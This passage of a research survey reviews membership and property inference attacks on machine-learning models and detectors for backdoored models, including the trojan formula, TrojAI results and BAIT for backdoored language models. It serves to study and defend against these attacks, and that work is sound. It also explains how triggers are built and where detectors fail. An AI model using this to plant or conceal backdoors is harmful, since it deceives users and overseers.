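| Real records | 20 | 0.935 | 0.994 | 0.96 |
| Drawn from feature frequencies | 20 | 0.795 | 0.991 | 0.87 |
| Synthesised by querying the victim | 8 | 0.896 | 0.526 | 0.73 |

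The 90% accuracy that Shokri and colleagues highlight for fully synthetic data is actually the precision in the last row. That attack missed almost half the members and had the lowest accuracy of the three. It also used the fewest shadow models, so the synthetic data may not be the only cause of its lower accuracy.

Shokri and colleagues tested the attack on the location model using 60 shadow models trained on noisy data. Precision was 0.678 with real data, 0.666 with 10% of features flipped and 0.613 with 20% flipped, while recall stayed at 0.98 or higher. They call the attack robust to wrong assumptions about the data. That is fair for 10% noise, but 20% noise removed more than a third of the attack's margin in precision over the 0.5 expected from guessing.

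### Image classifiers and countermeasures

Shokri and colleagues trained their own victim models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of 60,000 small photographs each, in 10 and 100 classes. They used 100 shadow models for each collection. With the largest training sets, the victim models' test accuracies were only 60% and 20%. They do not give the training accuracies, but they describe both models as heavily overfitted. The attack's median precision was 0.71 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 on CIFAR-100, with recall close to 1. If the victim models had classified their training images perfectly, the simple rule's precision would have been about 0.63 and 0.83.

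Hiding part of the output gave little protection. Against a neural network trained on the purchase data, the attack was 92% accurate whether the network returned all the confidences, returned only the top three, or rounded the confidences to three decimal places. When the network returned only the predicted label, the attack's accuracy dropped to 66%, about what the simple rule would achieve against this network, whose test accuracy was also 66%.

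*Regularisation*, which penalises large parameters during training to limit overfitting, worked better. A moderate penalty cut the attack's accuracy to 77% and raised the victim's test accuracy from 66% to 72%. A penalty ten times stronger cut the attack's accuracy to 53%, close to random guessing, but lowered the victim's test accuracy to 63%.

### Equal numbers and overfitted victims

Every test used as many non-members as members. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) points out that, in practice, members are usually a small part of the population an attacker might ask about. The attack on Google's 100-class purchase model identified 99.4% of members but also labelled about 7% of non-members as members, a rate calculated from its precision. If only one candidate in ten were a member, its precision would fall from 94% to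 about 62%. With one in a hundred, it would be about 13%, so most of the people labelled as members would not have been in the data.

The victim models were also much more overfitted than a careful developer would accept. *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban, 2026) measured the effect of overfitting on a newer attack that tests each record separately. Against an image classifier with 100% training accuracy and 77% test accuracy, the attack found 19.56% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Training the classifier on randomly cropped, mirrored and otherwise altered copies of the images lowered its training accuracy to 95% and raised its test accuracy to 89%. The attack then found 0.18% of members, barely more than the 0.1% expected from guessing.

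The 2016 scores therefore show how well the attack worked on models of that time. They do not estimate the risk from a well-trained model today, and a low score from the same attack does not prove that a model is safe. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) still includes a shadow-model attack among its tasks for AI agents that audit medical models, but warns that the attack may understate the true leakage.

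### One shadow model, and data from another domain

In *ML-Leaks*, Salem, Zhang and colleagues (2018) aimed to show that the attack needs far less than Shokri and colleagues had assumed. They used one shadow model and one attack classifier for all classes. They gave the classifier only the three highest confidences, in descending order and without class labels.

On CIFAR-100, this attack had a precision and recall of 0.95, compared with 0.95 and 0.94 for the original method with ten shadow models. On four other datasets, using ten shadow models instead of one made no significant difference. A single shadow model supplies thousands of labelled outputs, and the membership signal in these tests was strong. The CIFAR-100 victim's training accuracy was 78 points higher than its test accuracy, a large enough gap for the simple rule to be right 89% of the time.

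Baluta and colleagues reject the claim that one shadow model is enough. They found that the accuracy of the single-model attack depends on how much outputs vary between models trained on different samples of data. More variation on training records made the attack less accurate, as expected if the shadow model then resembles the victim less, but more variation on unseen records made it more accurate. Their results do not show that using more shadow models would improve the attack.

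Salem and colleagues next assumed that the attacker does not know the victim's architecture. On the 100-class purchase data, precision was 0.89 when the shadow model matched the victim, 0.86 when they halved settings such as the number of hidden neurons, and 0.82 when they doubled them. The attack did poorly when the shadow model was a different kind of classifier from the victim, such as a random forest (a collection of decision trees) imitating a neural network. They therefore trained a neural network, a random forest and a logistic regression on the same data and pooled the outputs. This worked about as well as knowing the victim's type when the victim was a neural network or a logistic regression, but somewhat less well for a random forest, where precision fell from 1.00 to 0.94. The victim's type was always among the three, so the test does not cover a fourth type.

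They also trained the shadow model on data unrelated to the victim's. Sorting the three confidences and dropping the class names makes this possible, because the confidences then have the same form whether the victim classifies photographs or text. With a shadow model trained on newsgroup posts, the attack on the CIFAR-100 victim had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.93. On Google's service, the attack on the purchase model had a precision of 0.80 with a shadow model trained on location data, compared with 0.90 with one trained on purchase data.

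The transfer worked between datasets where the confidences for members and non-members formed similar, well-separated clusters. It failed for other pairs, such as handwritten digits and the 10-class purchase data, where the clusters were not clear. When Salem and colleagues compared this attack with their others, they showed results only for the best source dataset for each victim. A real attacker would not know which records were members, and so could not check which source was best.

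### Thresholds without shadow models

The last attack in *ML-Leaks* classifies a record as a member if the victim model's highest confidence, for any class, is above a threshold. It uses no shadow model or attack classifier. Salem and colleagues sent the victim 1,000 random inputs, which almost certainly were not in its training data, and chose a threshold that only the top 10% of the resulting highest confidences exceeded. The highest confidence alone gave an AUC above 0.8 on several datasets. With the chosen threshold, the attack was only slightly worse than the shadow-model versions on most datasets but did poorly on some, including the 10-class purchase data. No single fixed threshold worked for all the datasets.

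Yeom and colleagues had already tried a similar test that requires the record's correct label. It compares the victim model's error on the record with the average error on the training data, a figure that developers often publish. The test found over 99% of members, as the original attack did. Its precision was 0.505 on handwritten digits, compared with 0.517 for shadow training; 0.694 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.72 to 0.74; and 0.874 on CIFAR-100, compared with over 0.99.

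Yeom and colleagues describe this precision as only slightly lower, but on CIFAR-100 it means misclassifying about 14% of non-members as members, instead of 1% or less. The two sets of scores come from different target networks, which may explain part of the difference.

Thresholds soon became a standard baseline. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) used a confidence threshold in most of its experiments because it performed nearly as well as a neural network trained on shadow models. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) improved these tests by setting a separate threshold for each class, and recommended running them alongside any attack that uses a neural network.

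## Classifying models as backdoored or clean from chosen queries, 2018 onward

In membership inference, the attacker queries the victim model with the record being tested. An attacker inferring a property of the whole model can choose any inputs, and some reveal more than others. Researchers first optimised the queries to infer how a model was built, then used the same technique to look for backdoors.

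### Inferring a model's design from its outputs

*Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh, Augustin and colleagues, 2017) tried to infer 12 facts about classifiers of handwritten digits. Most were about the architecture, such as the number of layers, and the rest were about the training algorithm and data. The team trained 10,000 networks with randomly chosen settings and discarded those that were less than 98% accurate. They trained the meta-classifier on 5,000 networks and tested it on 1,000 others.

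They compared three ways to query a model:

- Send every model the same 100 ordinary digit images and predict all 12 facts from the joined outputs. This was right 73.4% of the time on average, against 34.9% for guessing.
- Craft a single image for which the victim's own answer gives the fact away. For instance, models with a "max-pooling" layer, which shrinks an image by keeping the largest value in each small area, would classify one such image as a 1, and models without it would classify it as a 0. This worked 94.8% of the time for max-pooling, but the average over all the facts was only 52.7%.
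- Optimise 100 query images together with the meta-classifier. This had the highest average accuracy, 80.1%.

The outputs also contained information about the training data. Each network was trained on the whole digit collection, one of its halves or one of its quarters. The third method correctly identified which of these seven sets was used 95.6% of the time.

Less detailed outputs leaked less information. With ordinary images, average accuracy was 69.7% when the victim model only ranked the ten digits, 54.4% when it returned only the least likely digit, and 39.5% when it returned only the most likely digit. Accurate classifiers nearly always agree on the most likely digit, so it reveals little about how they differ.

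Oh and colleagues also tested victims unlike any of the shadow models and measured how much of the accuracy above chance remained. The third method kept 81% of it when the victims had more layers than any shadow model, and 70% when both their training algorithm and their batch size (the number of examples processed per update) differed from those of every shadow model.

### Simulating an unknown backdoor

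Xu and colleagues adapted the approach in Meta Neural Trojan Detection, a method for a defender such as a marketplace that vets the models it offers. The defender has black-box access to the victim model and a small set of clean data, but does not know what the trigger looks like or what it does. Because the meta-classifier still needs examples of backdoored models, the defender creates many different backdoors at random.

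Each backdoor turns a clean input x into an altered input x′ and assigns it a new label, y_t:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·((1 − α)t + αx)

The formula applies separately to each entry of the input, such as each pixel of an image. The symbols are:

- m, the mask, which is 1 where the trigger covers the input and 0 elsewhere
- t, the trigger's pattern
- α, its transparency, from 0 for an opaque trigger to nearly 1 for a very faint one
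- y_t, the class that the backdoored model should give to any input with the trigger

If a pixel has brightness 0.4 and the pattern has brightness 1, the pixel stays at 0.4 outside the mask. Inside the mask, an opaque trigger changes it to 1, while a trigger with α = 0.9 changes it to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46.

For images, about four-fifths of the sampled triggers were squares between two and five pixels wide, placed at random. The rest were faint and covered the whole image. The defender trains each backdoored shadow model on the clean data plus some altered copies, and each clean shadow model on the clean data alone.

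### Tuning the queries

The query set has 10 inputs, which gives 100 numbers per model for a ten-class task. The meta-classifier, a small neural network, turns these into a score that should be higher for backdoored models.

Random queries are a poor choice because a backdoored model behaves normally on most inputs. Xu and colleagues therefore optimise the query set X together with the meta-classifier's parameters θ, to minimise

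Σ_i L(M_θ(F_X(f_i)), b_i)

As before, f_i is a shadow model, b_i is its label and F_X(f_i) is its feature vector, here for the query set X. M_θ is the meta-classifier, and L is the penalty for a wrong prediction. The queries start as random noise. At each step, the defender computes the *gradient*, which is how much the total penalty would change with a slight change to each meta-classifier parameter or query pixel, and uses it to adjust the parameters and pixels together to reduce the penalty.

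As an invented example, suppose that on a random query, clean shadow models have a mean confidence of 0.50 in some class and backdoored ones have 0.51. If brightening one pixel would raise the backdoored mean to 0.55 and leave the clean mean at 0.50, the two groups would be easier to tell apart, so the optimisation brightens that pixel.

The queries affect the penalty only through the shadow models' outputs, so computing the gradient requires the shadow models' parameters, which the defender has from training them. The defender needs only the victim model's outputs on the finished queries, so black-box access is enough. Without tuning the queries, the AUC was up to 30 percentage points lower.

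Text is an exception because words cannot change by small amounts. For film reviews, the team instead tuned the lists of numbers that represent words inside the network. The defender must then feed such numbers directly into the victim model, which ordinary black-box access does not allow.

### How well it detected backdoors

Xu and colleagues trained 2,048 backdoored and 2,048 clean shadow models for each task, using 2% of the training data. They trained the models to be classified on a separate 50%. For each kind of trigger, they tested the detector on 256 backdoored models and 256 clean ones. The table gives the AUC for this detector and for a second version trained only on clean shadow models.

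| Victim's task | Trigger | Both kinds of shadow model | Clean shadow models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Small patch | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Handwritten digits | Blended into whole image | 1.00 | 0.50 or less |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Small patch | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Blended into whole image | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Spoken commands | Short segment | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Spoken commands | Blended into whole recording | 1.00 | 0.86 |
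| Household or business electricity use | A few hours | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Household or business electricity use | Blended into whole record | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews | One or two added words | 0.89 | 0.50 or less |

The full method had an average AUC of just over 0.97. It worked on CIFAR-10 even though the shadow models there were only 39% accurate and the victim models 61%. The clean-only version should in principle flag any model that looks unusual, but it did no better than chance in two of the nine tests. Xu and colleagues do not explain why it worked for some tasks and not others.

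Preparing the detector for handwritten digits took about 14 hours, nearly all of it spent training shadow models. Checking a model then took under three milliseconds, while the other detectors tested needed between 27 seconds and 12 minutes per model. In *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) object that a user with the skill and computing power to build the detector could train their own model instead, which might take an hour. The objection is fair for someone checking one model, but it applies less to a marketplace that checks many models for the same task, or to a buyer with too little data to train a good one.

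### Backdoors missing from the shadow models

The backdoors a defender generates at random will rarely include the one in the victim model. Xu and colleagues therefore tested the detector on several kinds of backdoor that the formula had not produced, and on victim models trained on data from a different collection.

| What was new to the meta-classifier | AUC, digits | AUC, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
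| Five larger or more scattered trigger shapes | 0.97 to 1.00 | 0.89 to 0.98 |
| A trigger that shifts every class to the next one | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| A backdoor added by modifying a finished model | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| A backdoor that stays inactive until the user adapts the model | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Victim's data source, with patch triggers | 0.99 | 0.83 |

Changing the type of backdoor hardly affected the results, so the meta-classifier had not just memorised the triggers in its training set. Changing the data source had a larger effect on CIFAR-10, where the shadow models were trained on photographs of similar things, such as camels instead of horses.

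Scores were also lower when the shadow models did not share the victim's architecture. In a test on photographs of cats and dogs, the team took each of six architectures in turn as the victim's and trained shadow models with the other five. The AUC was between 0.81 and 0.90. There were only 32 victims per architecture, too few to tell which architectures were harder to classify. The lower scores may not be due to architecture alone, because these tests also used far fewer shadow models than the main experiments.

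None of the backdoors in these tests was designed to evade the detector, and its accuracy falls when a backdoor's maker anticipates it.

### A retest with other thresholds and training lengths

A defender needs a threshold to judge a single model, and the AUC does not provide one. According to Qiu and colleagues, the released code used the median score of the test models as the threshold, which a defender with only one model to check would not have. They used the median score of the shadow models instead and tested five meta-classifiers on digits and five on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was between 49.8% and 52.5%, about the same as guessing.

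The scores shifted between the shadow models and the victims. For one of the digit meta-classifiers, the median score was −4.7 for shadow models and about 16 for victims, so almost every victim, clean or backdoored, scored above the threshold. A defender could set a better threshold with a few clean models known to resemble the victim, but may not have any in practice.

Qiu and colleagues then varied how long the victims trained and found that even the ranking depended on it. In the original CIFAR-10 setup, clean shadow models made 100 passes over 1,000 images and clean victims made 4 passes over 25,000, so with 100 images per update, both received 1,000 updates. When the clean victims made 8 passes and the backdoored ones still made 4, the AUC for patch triggers fell from 0.96 to 0.50.

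They conclude that the meta-classifier gives high scores to thoroughly trained models, not just to backdoored ones. Xu and colleagues add the altered inputs to the clean data instead of replacing any of it, so a backdoored shadow model receives 5% to 50% more updates than a clean one over the same number of passes. The meta-classifier could partly be detecting this extra training, which may help explain the high scores.

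In a more realistic test, Qiu and colleagues trained 20 clean and 20 backdoored victims until they stopped improving, using a larger architecture than that of the shadow models. The AUC was 0.43, which is indistinguishable from chance with so few models. When the clean victims trained for twice as long as the backdoored ones, the AUC fell to 0.13, so clean models usually scored higher than backdoored ones. The first comparison changed both the architecture and the training length, so it is unclear which caused the poor result. Xu and colleagues got better results on new architectures with a meta-classifier trained on five architectures, which may have learned to ignore some differences between them.

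The two sets of results are compatible. The detector transferred well to new backdoors when clean and backdoored victims were otherwise trained similarly, but a difference in training unrelated to any backdoor could hide or reverse the signal. A defender usually does not know how long a supplier trained a model.

### Competitions on models from someone else

Researchers soon developed other meta-classifiers for backdoors. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes one that uses a network's responses to a set of trigger-like test patterns and another that uses the single-pixel changes that most affect the network's predictions.

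The largest independent tests came from TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), describes competition rounds in which the organisers released labelled clean and backdoored models, which served the same purpose as shadow models. The organisers then ran entrants' detectors on hidden models. The detectors had white-box access, so many entrants used the models' parameters instead of queries.

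Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, entered a simple meta-classifier. It selects the 1,000 weights that individually best separate clean from backdoored models, then fits a logistic regression to them. If all the models started from the same pretrained network, it first subtracts that network's weights, leaving only the changes made by later training. The table compares its AUC with that of the best competing entry.

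| Round | Victims' task | Linear meta-classifier | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Finding objects in images | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Classifying images | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13 | Finding objects in images | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Choosing actions in a simulated environment | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Answering questions about text | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Choosing actions in a simulated environment | 0.89 | 1.00 |

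Huster and colleagues attribute their failure in round 13 to differences between the hidden and released models, which came from different distributions and had different triggers. New triggers alone do not necessarily cause such a failure. In a separate experiment on small image classifiers, they trained the meta-classifier on one type of trigger, tested it on another, and obtained AUCs between 0.83 and 1.00.

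That result depended on sorting each layer's weights by size, a crude way to handle the neuron-order problem that Ganju and colleagues had addressed. Without sorting, the AUC was between 0.45 and 0.63. Sorting helped with networks trained from random starting weights but made detection worse in round 11, where the networks started from the same pretrained weights. Their neurons were probably still in corresponding positions, so sorting discarded useful information.

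The competitions also faced the threshold problem. TrojAI originally ranked detectors by *cross-entropy*, which penalises confident wrong predictions, but many early detectors separated backdoored from clean models well while giving badly calibrated probabilities. The organisers later switched to the AUC, which ignores calibration. In round 16, the linear meta-classifier had an AUC of 0.89 but a cross-entropy of 0.69, the same as a detector that assigns every model a 50% probability of being backdoored.

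The winner of round 13 used *trigger inversion*, which searches for a change to the input that makes the victim model behave as if a backdoor had been triggered. It examines each victim separately, so it doesn't need a meta-classifier trained on other models. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as models grew, although it takes much more computation per model. They found that weight-based classifiers worked best on small models when reference models were available, and much less well on large, complex ones.

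Reese and colleagues also found that honestly trained models can acquire triggers by accident, for example by learning to associate cows with grass. Flagging such a model identifies a real weakness but would count as a false alarm in the competition.

### Backdoored language models

Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, developed TABDet, a meta-classifier for models that perform different language tasks. It adds many candidate triggers to ordinary text and records each model's confidence in the correct label. Backdoored models have unusually low confidence for a tiny share of these inputs. Because the tasks have different numbers and kinds of labels, TABDet summarises the confidences as a histogram and a set of quantiles, which have the same form for every task, so one small neural network can learn from all the models together. The method still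 requires a correct label for each input, which free-text generation does not have.

For chat models, the best results in TrojAI came from BAIT, a method without a meta-classifier. BAIT looks for the reply that a backdoor is meant to produce. It tries each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary as the start of a reply to many ordinary prompts, and checks whether the model continues with the same words unusually often. A backdoored model tends to complete the planted reply once it has the beginning. BAIT won both language-model rounds, and Reese and colleagues report an AUC of 1.00 in round 19, including on a revised set of models that its developers had not adjusted it for. On a wider collection of 125 models, about half backdoored, its average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for methods adapted from earlier work.

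Most of the planted replies in these tests were fixed sequences of 5 to 20 words, which is what BAIT searches for. A backdoor that changed a model's behaviour more generally would have no single reply to find. Reese and colleagues still call large language models an unsolved security problem, because the number of possible inputs is enormous and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation instead of a particular phrase. A meta-classifier would also need many labelled models, and some of TrojAI's later rounds supplied only one clean and one backdoored model.

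## What remains when shadow and victim data are kept apart, 2021 to 2022

Ganju and colleagues reported 97% accuracy in telling whether a model's training data was 38% or 65% women, but their shadow and victim models shared training records. A real attacker would seldom have the victim's data, and when Suri and Evans repeated the test with separate data, the accuracy fell to 62%. They also precisely defined what a property inference attack has to achieve and proposed a way to compare attacks on different properties.

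### The distribution-inference game

The definition describes a game between a trainer and an attacker. Both know a public distribution of records, D, and two ways to transform it, G_0 and G_1. For instance, G_0 might adjust D so that 38% of the records describe women, and G_1 so that 65% do.

1. The trainer secretly picks b, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. The trainer draws a dataset S from the transformed distribution G_b(D).
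3. The trainer trains a model M on S and gives the attacker access to it.
4. The attacker names a value b̂ and wins if b̂ = b.

The attacker's *advantage* is

|Pr(b̂ = 1 given b = 1) − Pr(b̂ = 1 given b = 0)|

Yeom and colleagues used this quantity for membership inference, and accuracy is again ½ + ½ × advantage. An accuracy of 62% therefore corresponds to an advantage of 0.24.

The attacker has to identify the distribution from which the dataset S was drawn. Recognising a few individual records reveals something about S but does not help with the next dataset from the same source. Suri and Evans regard this focus on the distribution as the main difference from membership inference. It also means that differential privacy, which protects single records, does not directly limit this attack. The definition covers more than proportions, since G_0 and G_1 could, for example, change the average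 number of links in a graph.

### Converting accuracy into records

An accuracy of 95% is more impressive when the two distributions are nearly the same. To put attacks on a common scale, Suri and Evans ask how many records an attacker would need to draw directly from the training distribution to do equally well. They call this number n_leaked. For two proportions and an observed accuracy ω, the formula is

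n_leaked = log(4ω(1 − ω)) / log(max(r, s))

The ratio r is the smaller proportion of records with the property divided by the larger, and s is the same ratio for records without it. For proportions of 50% and 100%, r is 0.5 and s is 0. An accuracy of 95% in telling them apart then gives log(0.19)/log(0.5), or 2.4, reported as about 3. For 50% and 52%, r is 0.96, and the same accuracy gives about 42.

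The formula comes from a limit on what anyone could infer from n records. The best possible accuracy is ½ + ½δ, where δ is the *total variation distance* between the two distributions of n-record samples. This distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Suri and Evans show that δ is at most the smaller of √(1 − rⁿ) and √(1 − sⁿ). Setting this bound equal to the advantage and solving for n gives n_leaked.

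Because the calculation uses an upper limit on accuracy, n_leaked is a lower bound on the number of records needed, and it can be far too low. With 42 records, the best possible test would distinguish 50% from 52% correctly only about 55% of the time, and 95% accuracy would take roughly 6,800 records. The formula is much closer for 50% against 100%, where the true number is between three and four. n_leaked therefore understates the strength of attacks that distinguish similar proportions.

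### From 97% to 62%

The victim models in the census test predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Suri and Evans first copied the 2018 design and closely reproduced its results. They then changed the design, dividing the records between attacker and trainer with no overlap. Every training set had the same number of randomly drawn records, whatever its share of women. In *Formalizing Distribution Inference Risks*, a shorter version of the study, Suri and Evans (2021) explain that they also balanced the divisions by sex, race and income, so that changing one proportion would not change another.

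For each distribution, the attacker trained 800 shadow models and the trainer produced 1,000 victim models. The meta-classifier was the set-based network from 2018. The table also gives results for the Threshold Test, which uses only a model's accuracy.

| Training data to tell apart | Meta-classifier, 2018 design | Meta-classifier, separate data | Threshold Test, separate data |
|---|---|---|---|
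| 38% or 65% women | 97% | 62.1% | 62.7% |
| 0% or 87% white people | 100% | 99.9% | 92.4% |

Under the formula, the result for women fell from about 4 records to about 0.1. However, Suri and Evans report about 0.03 for the accuracy of 62.7%, where their formula gives 0.12, and about 11 for the 99.9% in the second row, where it gives 2.7. They do not explain either figure.

Suppose an attacker sees one record from the training distribution and answers "65%" if it describes a woman and "38%" if it describes a man. This attacker is right 63.5% of the time, slightly more often than the meta-classifier, which used 1,600 shadow models. To be right 97% of the time, an attacker would have to see roughly 45 records.

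Suri and Evans conclude that the 2018 attack told the datasets apart by differences other than the share of women. That is the most likely explanation, though the retest doesn't prove it. They changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the drop. They also note that the new design adds random variation between models, which makes any pattern harder to learn. Part of the drop may therefore be a real signal that became harder to detect. Under either explanation, an attacker without the victim's data should not expect to reach 97%.

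### How a meta-classifier detects the wrong difference

A meta-classifier learns whatever best separates the two groups of shadow models, which may not be the property the attacker wants to infer. The new design removed three other clues the meta-classifier might have used.

The first was the share of high earners. Suppose, for example, that 30% of men and 10% of women in the data earn more than $50,000. A training set with 38% women then has 22.4% high earners, and one with 65% women has 17%. Networks trained on the second set will predict a high income less often, and the meta-classifier can detect this difference from the output neuron's bias without picking up any information about sex. It would then be wrong about a victim whose training data had few women and few high earners.

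Dataset size was another. If an experimenter starts with 1,000 records, 38% of them about women, and deletes records about men until women make up 65%, 585 records are left. Each pass over the smaller set has fewer updates. This kind of difference caused the backdoor detector to err in the retest by Qiu and colleagues.

The third clue was the records themselves. If the same records appear in many of the training sets labelled "65%", the meta-classifier can learn their effect on the parameters. It will then recognise victims trained on those records, but not victims trained on new records with the same proportion of women.

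An experiment on botnets, networks of hijacked computers, shows how much separating the data can matter. The victim models were trained to find hijacked machines in graphs of network traffic. The attacker tried to infer whether the training graphs had an average *clustering coefficient*, which measures how often two neighbours of a node are linked to each other, below 0.0061 or above 0.0071. When both sides drew their graphs from the same pool, the meta-classifier was almost perfect on 1,000 models after training on only ten. Its accuracy fell to about 51% when they drew from separate pools.

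Testing on more victims would not have revealed the problem, because every new victim from the shared pool would have had the same clue. Earlier results with shared data, such as those of Parisot and colleagues on convolutional networks, may have the same problem.

Some attackers hold part of the victim's data. For example, the cohorts that may have gone into LORIS, the cancer model, were public. Recognising records is a valid attack for someone who holds such data, but it reveals which data the owner used rather than a general property of the population the data came from.

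### What survived

The attack on race still worked because one of the two datasets had no white people. Race and sex are inputs to the census models. If a group never appears in the training data, the input that marks it is always off, so training has no examples for adjusting that input's weights. In a separate test of sex, the meta-classifier distinguished datasets with 0% women from those with 10% essentially every time, but it was right only 52% of the time when choosing between 10% and 20%.

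Suri and Evans write that accuracy was close to 100% whenever either sex was missing. Their detailed results support this only for datasets without women. When one dataset had no men and the other had between 10% and 90% women, average accuracy was between 74% and 83%.

The attack worked much better on models that predict from hand X-rays whether a child is older than 11. Here the attacker infers the share of girls. The table compares the meta-classifier's accuracy on this task with its accuracy on the census models and on models that classify celebrity photographs by sex.

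| Proportions to tell apart | Women, census | Girls, X-rays | Old people, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% or 30% | 50% | 81% | 50% |
| 50% or 60% | 55% | 60% | 49% |
| 20% or 50% | 57% | 99% | 55% |
| 50% or 80% | 67% | 97% | 62% |
| 20% or 80% | 65% | 100% | 79% |

On the X-ray models, a gap of 30 percentage points was always enough for the attack to exceed 90% accuracy. Sex was not an input to these models, so the attack did not depend on a weight that training had left untouched. Suri and Evans say they do not understand why this dataset leaks so much more than the others. One possible reason is that girls' bones mature earlier than boys', so the right answer for a given X-ray depends on the child's sex. The networks the attacker read were also small, with two layers on top of a ready-made image network.

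The other large leak came from models that assign computer science papers to subject areas, using a graph of which papers cite which. The attacker inferred the average number of links per paper. The team divided the papers by year of publication to prevent overlap between the shadow and victim data. The meta-classifier distinguished an average of 13 from 12 or 14 about 90% of the time, and was nearly always right when the other average was further from 13. Its accuracy was lower at the ends of the range, at 52% for 9 against 10 and 64% for 15 against 16.

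In the citation test, the team changed the average number of links per paper by removing papers with many links or papers with few. The meta-classifier may therefore have reacted to the absence of one kind of paper rather than to the average itself. A stricter test would use a victim whose data had a low average for some other reason.

### Estimating a proportion directly

In practice, an attacker seldom knows that the proportion must be one of two values. Suri and Evans therefore also trained the meta-classifier as a regression, which estimates the proportion. They trained it on shadow models at every proportion from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, or from 20% to 80% for the X-rays, and tested it on victim models at these proportions and at the midpoints between them.

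The table converts their mean squared errors into typical errors in percentage points. The last column gives the typical error of an attacker who always answers 50%.

| Property | Regression | Always answering 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Women, census | 23 | 32 |
| White people, census | 30 | 32 |
| Women, photographs | 17 | 32 |
| Old people, photographs | 22 | 32 |
| Girls, X-rays | 3 | 20 |

The estimates are good enough to use for X-rays, almost worthless for race in the census data, and only rough for the other three properties. On the citation graphs, the typical error in the average number of links was about 0.6 on a scale from 9 to 17. It was only about 0.3 for averages of 12.5 and 13.5, which were absent from the meta-classifier's training examples.

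Suri and Evans draw a more worrying conclusion from a version of n_leaked for regression. If an attacker estimates a proportion α as the share of N records with the property, the expected squared error is α(1 − α)/N. An attack with squared error e is therefore equivalent to seeing α(1 − α)/e records. The result is 269 records for the X-rays and between 5 and 11 for the other four properties in the table, much more than the fractions of a record found for two-way choices.

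The figures for those four properties are weak evidence of leakage, and the typical errors are a safer guide. An attacker who ignores the model and always answers 50% also scores about 8 records on average across the other proportions from 10% to 90%, because 50% is close to some of them. The regression scores also cannot be compared with the earlier ones, which are minimums.

Regression also improved the original two-way attack. The attacker estimates the victim's proportion and picks the closer of the two candidate proportions. Accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for the X-rays and about 4 for women in the photographs. Accuracy in distinguishing 20% old people from 50% rose from 55% to 66%.

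Suri and Evans suggest that a meta-classifier trained on only two proportions can rely on any signal that separates them, whereas one trained on many must rely on a signal that changes with the proportion. The regression also had shadow models from many more distributions, which may account for some of the gain. Using more distributions takes more computation, but no extra access to the victim or knowledge about it.

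### Eight hundred shadow models or a simple threshold

Suri and Evans compared the meta-classifier with two much less demanding attacks that need only the victim's predicted labels and some labelled test data from each candidate distribution.

The *Loss Test* uses no shadow models. The attacker measures the victim's accuracy on a sample from each distribution and picks the distribution with the higher accuracy. This fails when one sample is easier for all models, regardless of what data they were trained on.

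The *Threshold Test* corrects for this with 50 shadow models per distribution. The attacker measures their accuracy on both samples and keeps the sample on which the two groups of models differ more. For example, the groups might average 84% and 83% on the first sample, and 79% and 85% on the second. The attacker keeps the second sample and looks for the cut-off that best separates the groups, perhaps 82%. The attacker then assigns a victim that scores 80% on that sample to the first group.

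The Threshold Test beat the meta-classifier in about 30% of the experiments. In the retest with 38% and 65% women, it matched the meta-classifier with a sixteenth of the shadow models and no access to parameters. When one dataset was half white and the other mostly white, its accuracy approached 80%, while the meta-classifier did little better than guessing. But the meta-classifier was better on average, and far better on the X-rays. Neither of the low-compute attacks worked on the citation graphs.

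The Loss Test did best on the botnet graphs, where it was right 63% of the time with separate data and the other two attacks were close to chance. The models must therefore have contained some information about the property that the meta-classifier did not detect. Suri and Evans recommend trying the attacks that take less computation before training a meta-classifier. The same group later developed a stronger black-box attack based on KL divergence.

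An attacker with access to the parameters can also reduce computation by reading only some of the network's layers. To choose them, Suri and Evans look for an input that makes the number of active neurons in a layer differ as much as possible between the two groups of shadow models. They then rank the layers by how well that number separates the groups, which takes only about 20 models. On the X-ray networks, the first layer ranked highest. With 20 shadow models, a meta-classifier that read only this layer was 75% accurate on average, compared with 54% for one that read every layer. On the citation graphs, however, using the highest-ranked layer made the attack much worse.

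### Does a dataset-wide statistic harm anyone?

*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* rates the privacy risk of property inference as low. It bases this rating on the two harms that statisticians traditionally try to prevent when they release data, which are linking a record to a person and learning a confidential fact about a particular person. Revealing a statistic about a whole dataset does neither. For example, disclosing that an image generator learned mainly from pictures of white men may embarrass the developer but hardly exposes any of the men.

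The paper also argues that European rules treat releasing a model as if it were as dangerous as releasing its training data. That encourages developers to use protections such as differential privacy, which can lower a model's accuracy by ten percentage points or more. The paper's exception for federated learning covers cases such as a smartphone that trains on its owner's health measurements.

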